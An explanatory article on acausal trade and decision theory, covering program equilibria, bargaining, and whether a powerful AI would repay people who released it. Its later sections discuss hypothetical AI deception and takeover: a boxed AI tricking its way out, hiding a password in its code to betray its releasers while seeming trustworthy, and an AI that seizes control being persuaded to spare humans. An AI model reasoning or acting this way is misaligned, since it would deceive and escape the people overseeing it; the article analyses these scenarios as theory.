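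This works against a proposer that adjusts its demand to the other agent's policy. DiGiovanni points out that a proposer, like the fair agent, may refuse to adjust in order to avoid being exploited. A commenter suggested that the proposer might read the fair agent's source code and see that it would reject a high demand. DiGiovanni replied that a proposer committed to a high demand could equally expect the fair agent to read its code and give in.

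Yudkowsky has proposed a way for parties with different ideas of fairness to avoid a fight. Each party starts with the deal it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that get worse for itself and slightly worse for the other party. If their ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, they will meet at a deal that wastes some of the possible gains but is still better than fighting. Neither party can gain by starting with a greedier idea of fairness if the other's strategy stays fixed.

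However, both parties have to agree to use this procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system called Clippy, which has goals that people don't share, bargaining with another called Friendly. Clippy thinks Friendly will probably give in without the procedure. It also worries that Friendly will demand more if both know they can avoid the worst kind of fight, so it refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary promise.

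## How do arguments for acausal deals depend on who can predict whom, and when?

In an acausal deal, or acausal trade, each party does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same, although neither can affect what the other does. Some decision theorists think two agents could make such a deal without exchanging offers or learning what the other has done, if each could predict the other well enough.

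### What does an acausal deal need?

In the simplest model in *Acausal trade*, a series of posts by Stuart Armstrong, each agent has its own goals, is alone in a room and can act only there. The agents will never meet, and they may not know what the others want or whether any others exist. An agent might still give up a little progress on its own goals to advance another agent's.

This is worth doing only under certain conditions:

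- Each party can model the other well enough to judge whether it exists, what it wants and how it decides.
- Each party's conduct depends on what the other would do, so that a party that would give nothing gets nothing.
- Each party cares about what happens where the other one acts, and values what it would receive more than what it would give up.

An agent can model another party perfectly and still have no reason to make a deal with it. Suppose an LDT agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The agent defects, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does.

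The parties must also have thought about each other. *Counterfactual Mugging* and similar cases show how an agent can coordinate with itself across different situations by choosing a policy in advance. But *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that these cases don't show that agents can coordinate if they have never considered one another.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, distinguishes acausal trade, where the parties simulate each other, from cooperation between distant agents that think alike. Treutlein suspects that people might cooperate with similar agents, but that only superhuman AI systems could trade by simulating each other. The difference is one of degree, because an agent that relies on similarity still has to predict what a slightly different agent would do, while that agent tries to predict the first.

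Arguments for acausal deals also depend on whether the parties will interact afterwards. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, reserves "fully" for deals between agents that will never interact, such as copies in different universes. Copies in neighbouring rooms will interact once they have decided, so they can reward or punish each other in the ordinary way.

### A deal between Alice and Bob

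Treutlein gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend their units on either party's goals. Alice values every unit spent on her goals equally. When one party spends *x* units on Bob's goals, Bob gets a value of √(2*x*), so each extra unit from that party is worth less to him than the one before.

If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Now suppose Alice diverts 1 unit to Bob's goals and Bob diverts 1.5 units to hers. Alice gets 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, and Bob gets √2 + √7, or about 4.06. Both are better off, but each would do better still by keeping their resources while the other went ahead:

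| | Bob diverts 1.5 units | Bob diverts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice diverts 1 unit | Alice 10.5, Bob 4.06 | Alice 9, Bob 4.58 |
| Alice diverts nothing | Alice 11.5, Bob 2.65 | Alice 10, Bob 3.16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If neither can affect the other, CDT tells both to divert nothing.

For an agent that takes the dependence into account, the deal is worthwhile if the dependence is strong enough. Alice gives up 1 unit for a chance at 1.5, so she should go ahead if Bob's probability of diverting resources is at least about 67 percentage points higher when she would divert them than when she wouldn't. Bob gives up about 0.52 for a chance at 1.41, so a difference of about 37 percentage points is enough for him.

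Doubt about whether the other party exists has a similar effect. If Bob would certainly match Alice but might not exist, Alice needs to be more than two-thirds sure that he exists. In one of Treutlein's models, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each party assigns to the other's existence, because a party with more doubt expects less from the deal and so puts less into it. The gains fall more slowly as doubt grows if the value of extra resources declines faster.

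Alice and Bob must also choose the same deal without discussing it. Treutlein suggests that they might both think of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. In this example, Alice would divert about 1.85 units and Bob about 3.15, giving them about 11.31 and 3.84. But if Alice acted on this solution while Bob diverted only 1.5 units, she would get about 9.65, less than if she had ignored him.

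### How can one party's conduct depend on the other's?

Computer programs that can read each other's source code offer the clearest examples. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but changing a single character in one would make both defect.

FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, however the opponent's code is written. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each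 program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers two such programs, each with a limit on how long it searches for proofs. They run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, so neither answer can affect the other. On a purely causal view, each program would do better to print "defect". But a program that did so would have different code, and its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates.

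Reading the code makes the deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own program.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulation can also link two agents' behavior. But if two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real, they still defect, because they know from having watched the simulation that this game is real.

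The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. To stop this going on forever, the device refuses to start a further simulation 1% of the time. There are about 100 levels on average, and only one is real. Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen its opponent defect at a deeper level. Defecting benefits an agent if it is real, but if it is simulated, the agents at the levels above will see the defection and defect too. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, an agent that cares only about the real game should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that it is simulated.

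This gives even a CDT agent a reason to cooperate, just as a CDT agent that may be the predictor's simulation has a reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

### Which deals would a former CDT agent keep?

Son-of-CDT, the successor that a CDT agent would choose, repays people who examine it before deciding to help. It doesn't repay people who helped the agent before the change because they expected repayment, since the agent already has their help.

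One participant in an online debate argued that an agent that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) has reason to become one that makes acausal deals, but only deals that begin after that change. Parties that acted earlier can't count on the agent to reciprocate.

The limit is even stricter for fully acausal deals, because the agent's change can't affect a partner in another universe at any time. Unless the agent thinks it may be in a simulation that the partner is running, it has no reason to build a successor that would trade with that partner.

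EDT agents can make some acausal deals. An EDT passenger in Parfit's Hitchhiker refuses to pay because he can see that he is already in town. But in a fully acausal deal, the agent never sees whether its partner has cooperated, so it never reaches a point where it knows it can safely cheat.

The other side of the debate replied that an AI system capable of acausal deals may already have learned timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's early form of LDT, and would then have no reason to go back to CDT. The response was that a CDT agent could understand timeless decision theory perfectly without adopting it. The agent could use the theory to predict other agents while still judging its own choices by what they cause.

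The person who made this rejoinder accepted that an agent could be highly effective, approve of its own way of deciding and make acausal deals. They denied only that agents would become like this without anyone designing them to. The "only future deals" argument therefore applies to agents that start with CDT and control their own changes, but not to agents whose designers or training gave them a logical decision theory. Even an LDT agent, though, has no reason to repay earlier helpers whose help didn't depend on whether it would repay them.

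### Would a powerful AI repay the people who released it?

Soares thinks that some people misunderstand LDT when they hope a powerful AI would leave humanity part of the universe because LDT agents keep their bargains. He imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. People have locked it in a box and will release it if they think it will give them half the universe in return. Soares expects that such an AI would trick its way out, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it can't.

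The people study the AI's code without fully understanding it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe if they release it. By that estimate, releasing it is worth 50% × 1/2 = 25% of the universe, which may be more than they expect from the next AI that someone builds. But they would make the same guess about an AI that was going to betray them, so being willing to share doesn't make this AI any more likely to be released. It therefore has no incentive to give up half the universe, and the people get nothing.

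Let *r* be the probability that people would release the AI if it would pay them half the universe, and *t* the probability that they would release it if it wouldn't. If the AI values the universe in proportion to its share, it has an incentive to pay only if *r*/2 is greater than *t*, so people must be more than twice as likely to release it if it would pay. People who rely on a general impression of the code are equally likely to release it either way, which gives it no incentive to pay.

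Smaller requests need less accuracy. If people asked for 1% of the universe, *r* would only have to be about 1% higher than *t*. Soares doubts that this argument would secure even a single star system, which is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He thinks a very capable AI could study the people who released it and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place in its code. The remaining chance that their decision to release it had depended on whether it would grant their request could then be too small to justify giving up even one star.

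The AI has a reason to be easy to read if it won't be released otherwise, but a stronger reason to appear trustworthy while planning a betrayal. Soares imagines an AI with a password hidden in an obscure part of its code. It could cooperate with anyone capable enough to find the password and betray everyone else, so it could still trade with other powerful systems after cheating the people who released it.

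A reliable way of simulating the AI would help. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games where one player can give up some payoff to simulate another, and compares this to giving up payoff to let the other player make a credible commitment. But Soares argues that people who could read an AI well enough to check a bargain could probably build an AI that would help them without a bargain. That would make the bargain unnecessary for them, but it doesn't rule out deals between the AI and parties that can read it.

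### Could more capable successors make the deal?

Humanity's successors might meet the conditions for acausal deals that people today can't. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) recommends making sure that our descendants cooperate with distant agents, because our descendants will be smarter and better at finding out how to benefit those agents.

One proposal relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history keeps splitting into equally real branches. In some branches people might build an AI that shares their goals, and in others they might lose control to one that doesn't. Their successors in the first group of branches could do something to advance the goals of the AI in the second group if they predicted that it would spare the people there.

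Suppose people succeed in a share *p* of the relevant branches, and the AI cares about all of them in proportion to their share. Sparing one planet wherever it wins costs the AI 1 − *p* planets on average, so it will agree only if the successors pay more than (1 − *p*)/*p* planets wherever they win:

| Share of branches where people succeed | Payment needed for each planet spared |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 4 planets |
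| 0.1% | More than 999 planets |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | More than about 4 × 10²² planets |

Soares objects that a person who gives humanity a 20% chance of success shouldn't assume that it succeeds in 20% of branches. The outcome may already be almost settled, and the 20% may only reflect the person's ignorance of it. If success would now require luck equivalent to 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, the successors might not be able to buy a single star with everything they had.

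In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replies that the relevant branches could include those that split off 200 years ago, or other civilisations similar to ours. More of these might succeed. Supporters of this kind of deal compare it to insurance that everyone buys before knowing who will need it. A critic answers that people don't pool cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker, and more competent civilisations might likewise refuse to insure one that was always likely to fail.

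The successors may also no longer want to honour the deal. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai argues that nothing people do today would bind them. Matolcsi compares a promise made now to a child's solemn promise to spend a tiny fraction of any future fortune on action figures, which he thinks most adults would keep. Wei Dai doubts that humanity's successors would do the same, because they probably won't think they owe anything to their former selves and may care much more than people today about losing even a tiny fraction of their resources. If the AI can't predict whether the successors will honour the deal, it should value the deal less but needn't treat it as worthless. Another commenter suggested that a young AI would put the chance that they will at 50%.

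### Can simulations persuade a CDT agent?

In Matolcsi's own proposal, successful descendants of humanity would simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. If a simulated AI took over but permanently bound itself to leave the people on its planet alone, the descendants would give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it didn't, it would get none.

Let *s* be the probability that an AI in our world assigns to being in one of these simulations, and suppose it wants as many real planets as possible. By sparing people, it gains 10 planets if it is simulated and loses one if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means *s* is above about 9%.

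This reasoning doesn't require LDT, because sparing people in a simulation causes the payment. A participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* says more generally that even CDT allows deals based on simulation. These deals avoid the "only future deals" argument because the agent can't tell whether the party that might reward it is watching.

The timing still matters because an AI that discovers it is real no longer expects a payment and, if it follows CDT, will then take the planet. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to bind itself before it can find out. Soares thinks the AI will be able to tell that it is real, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation and provides a more convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist. Matolcsi answers that simulators with the resources of many galaxies could deceive a young AI, especially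 if they could alter what it observes.

Lucius Bushnaq objects that an AI that takes over could also run simulations, in which young AIs do well by ignoring what people want. If it usually wins, it will have more resources for this than humanity's successors. Bushnaq concludes that an AI with a good decision theory should ignore the number of simulations and consider only how likely people were to win and how much they would give it, as in the deal between branches.

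Matolcsi accepts this for ideal agents that maximise expected utility, but thinks the first AI to take over might reason more like a CDT agent. In that case, running many simulations would make the deal more persuasive and take few extra resources. But someone who values every planet equally would lose by giving away 10 planets in one branch to save one in another, so the deal appeals mainly to people who care especially about saving their own kind.

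The successors also can't simulate every civilisation. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* worried that each civilisation would be tempted to enjoy the rewards without giving any, and that trade might then collapse. The reply was that if each civilisation simulated a million others, each would also be simulated a million times on average. Civilisations could then reward only those that they saw rewarding others. This would remove the temptation if they all followed the rule, but the person who proposed it left open whether they could all come to follow it.

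### Can an agent be bound by a deal from before it existed?

Some people go further and argue that an agent should honour a deal that all possible agents would have made before knowing which of them would exist. The agent would then promote a mixture of all their goals, including those of agents that never existed.

Suppose one of two agents with different goals will be created, with equal probability. Whichever one exists gets 10 units of resources, and spending *x* units on either set of goals has a value of √*x*. Without a deal, each set of goals has a 50% chance of receiving all 10 units, for an average value of 1/2 × √10, or about 1.58. If either agent would split its resources equally between the two sets of goals, each set is certain to receive 5 units, with a value of √5, or about 2.24. Someone who didn't know which agent would exist could therefore want the deal, whichever set of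 goals they cared about.

But the agent that exists can get √10, or about 3.16, by keeping everything. In another post in the series, Armstrong (2017) describes the deal as insurance against non-existence that always comes too late. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging can profit by committing itself before the coin lands, but no agent can commit to anything before it exists. Once it exists, it has already won the toss, so agreeing to the deal only costs it money.

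Armstrong allows several exceptions:

- If someone simulated both agents before creating one, the simulations could have negotiated. An agent that might be one of those simulations may have reason to agree.
- If a large network of agents enforced the deal, keeping it could be profitable in the ordinary way.
- If every possible world is real, and the agent cares about what happens in the others, then its partners do exist and this is ordinary acausal trade.

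An updateless agent might still keep the deal because doing so was the best policy as judged from before the agent existed. Armstrong accepts that an agent might have some abstract reason to keep it, but points out that an agent that doesn't keep the deal would never profit by starting to. The updateless argument therefore wouldn't help persuade such an agent.

Suppose a programmer creates an agent only because she correctly predicts that it will repay her. Her choice depended on what the agent would do, as the driver's did in Parfit's Hitchhiker, so an LDT agent has a reason to repay her. A CDT agent doesn't, because refusing can't undo its creation. If the programmer would have created the agent whether or not it would repay her, LDT gives it no reason to do so either.

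### What would an extorter need?

Acausal extortion replaces the reward in an acausal deal with a threat that nobody sends. The target is supposed to work out for itself that some extorter exists, or will exist, and will harm it if it doesn't do what the extorter wants. For this to be profitable:

- The target must be able to predict what the extorter demands and whether it would carry out the threat.
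- The extorter must be able to tell whether the target gave in, and must harm it only if it didn't.
- The extorter must be willing to carry out the threat after a refusal, when this no longer gains it anything.
- The target must be an agent that gives in to such threats.

An extorter that comes into existence after the target has chosen can't affect that choice. If the extorter follows CDT, it therefore has no reason to punish the target, and neither would any successors it built. So a threat from the future is believable only if the extorter follows something like LDT or has some other reason to punish.

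Even an LDT extorter needs the target's choice to depend on whether the extorter would really punish. Suppose the extorter gains 10 units for each target that obeys and loses 1 unit for each target it punishes. Suppose also that 10% of targets obey out of a general fear of such threats, whether or not this extorter would punish anyone. If it punished the other 90%, it would lose an average of 0.9 units per target and gain nothing. Punishing would be worthwhile only if targets recognised this particular threat well enough for obedience to rise from 10% to more than about 18%.

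Soares argues that people who release an AI on a guess, without being able to read it, give it no reason to reward them. Likewise, people who fear a future extorter but can't predict it give it no reason to carry out its threats.

An extorter might instead simulate copies of a CDT agent and punish those that refuse its demands. If the agent cares about its own experiences and thinks it may be one of the copies, obeying could cause it to avoid the punishment. But the extorter would still need the resources to run convincing simulations. Soares expects LDT agents to refuse, because giving in would encourage others to threaten them. He adds that people who threaten an AI because the threat might work have already failed, since they would have to be willing to carry it out even if they knew it wouldn't work.

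Matolcsi tries to avoid making threats by ensuring that every simulated AI is glad to have existed. An AI that refused the deal would get no planets, but could still have a server to run on. Whether this avoids a threat depends on what would have happened to the AI if nobody had tried to influence it.

Extortion is harder to rule out between parties that can predict each other well. Kovarik and colleagues point out that one agent could use their recursive simulations to demand that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of deeper simulations is divisible by 10, which happens about a tenth of the time. With the payoffs used above, and nothing for an agent that cooperates while the other defects, the victim gets about 1.8 on average. That is less than the 2 from a fair arrangement but more than the 1 from mutual defection, so the victim has a reason to give in if the extorter won't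 change its demand.

Treutlein finds a similar problem in bargaining. If each party decides what it would do without a deal based on what strengthens its bargaining position, the deal they reach can leave one of them worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. Treutlein doubts that threats should affect cooperation between distant agents that never communicate, but doesn't rule it out, since such agents may still have to imagine how they would negotiate.

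The risk of blackmail affects whether people should promise to make acausal deals. One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal advised committing only to think carefully about the idea once humanity has safely built powerful AI. Matolcsi agreed that an unconditional promise would be a mistake while nobody knows how to handle blackmail, and suggested promising to go ahead unless serious new drawbacks appear.
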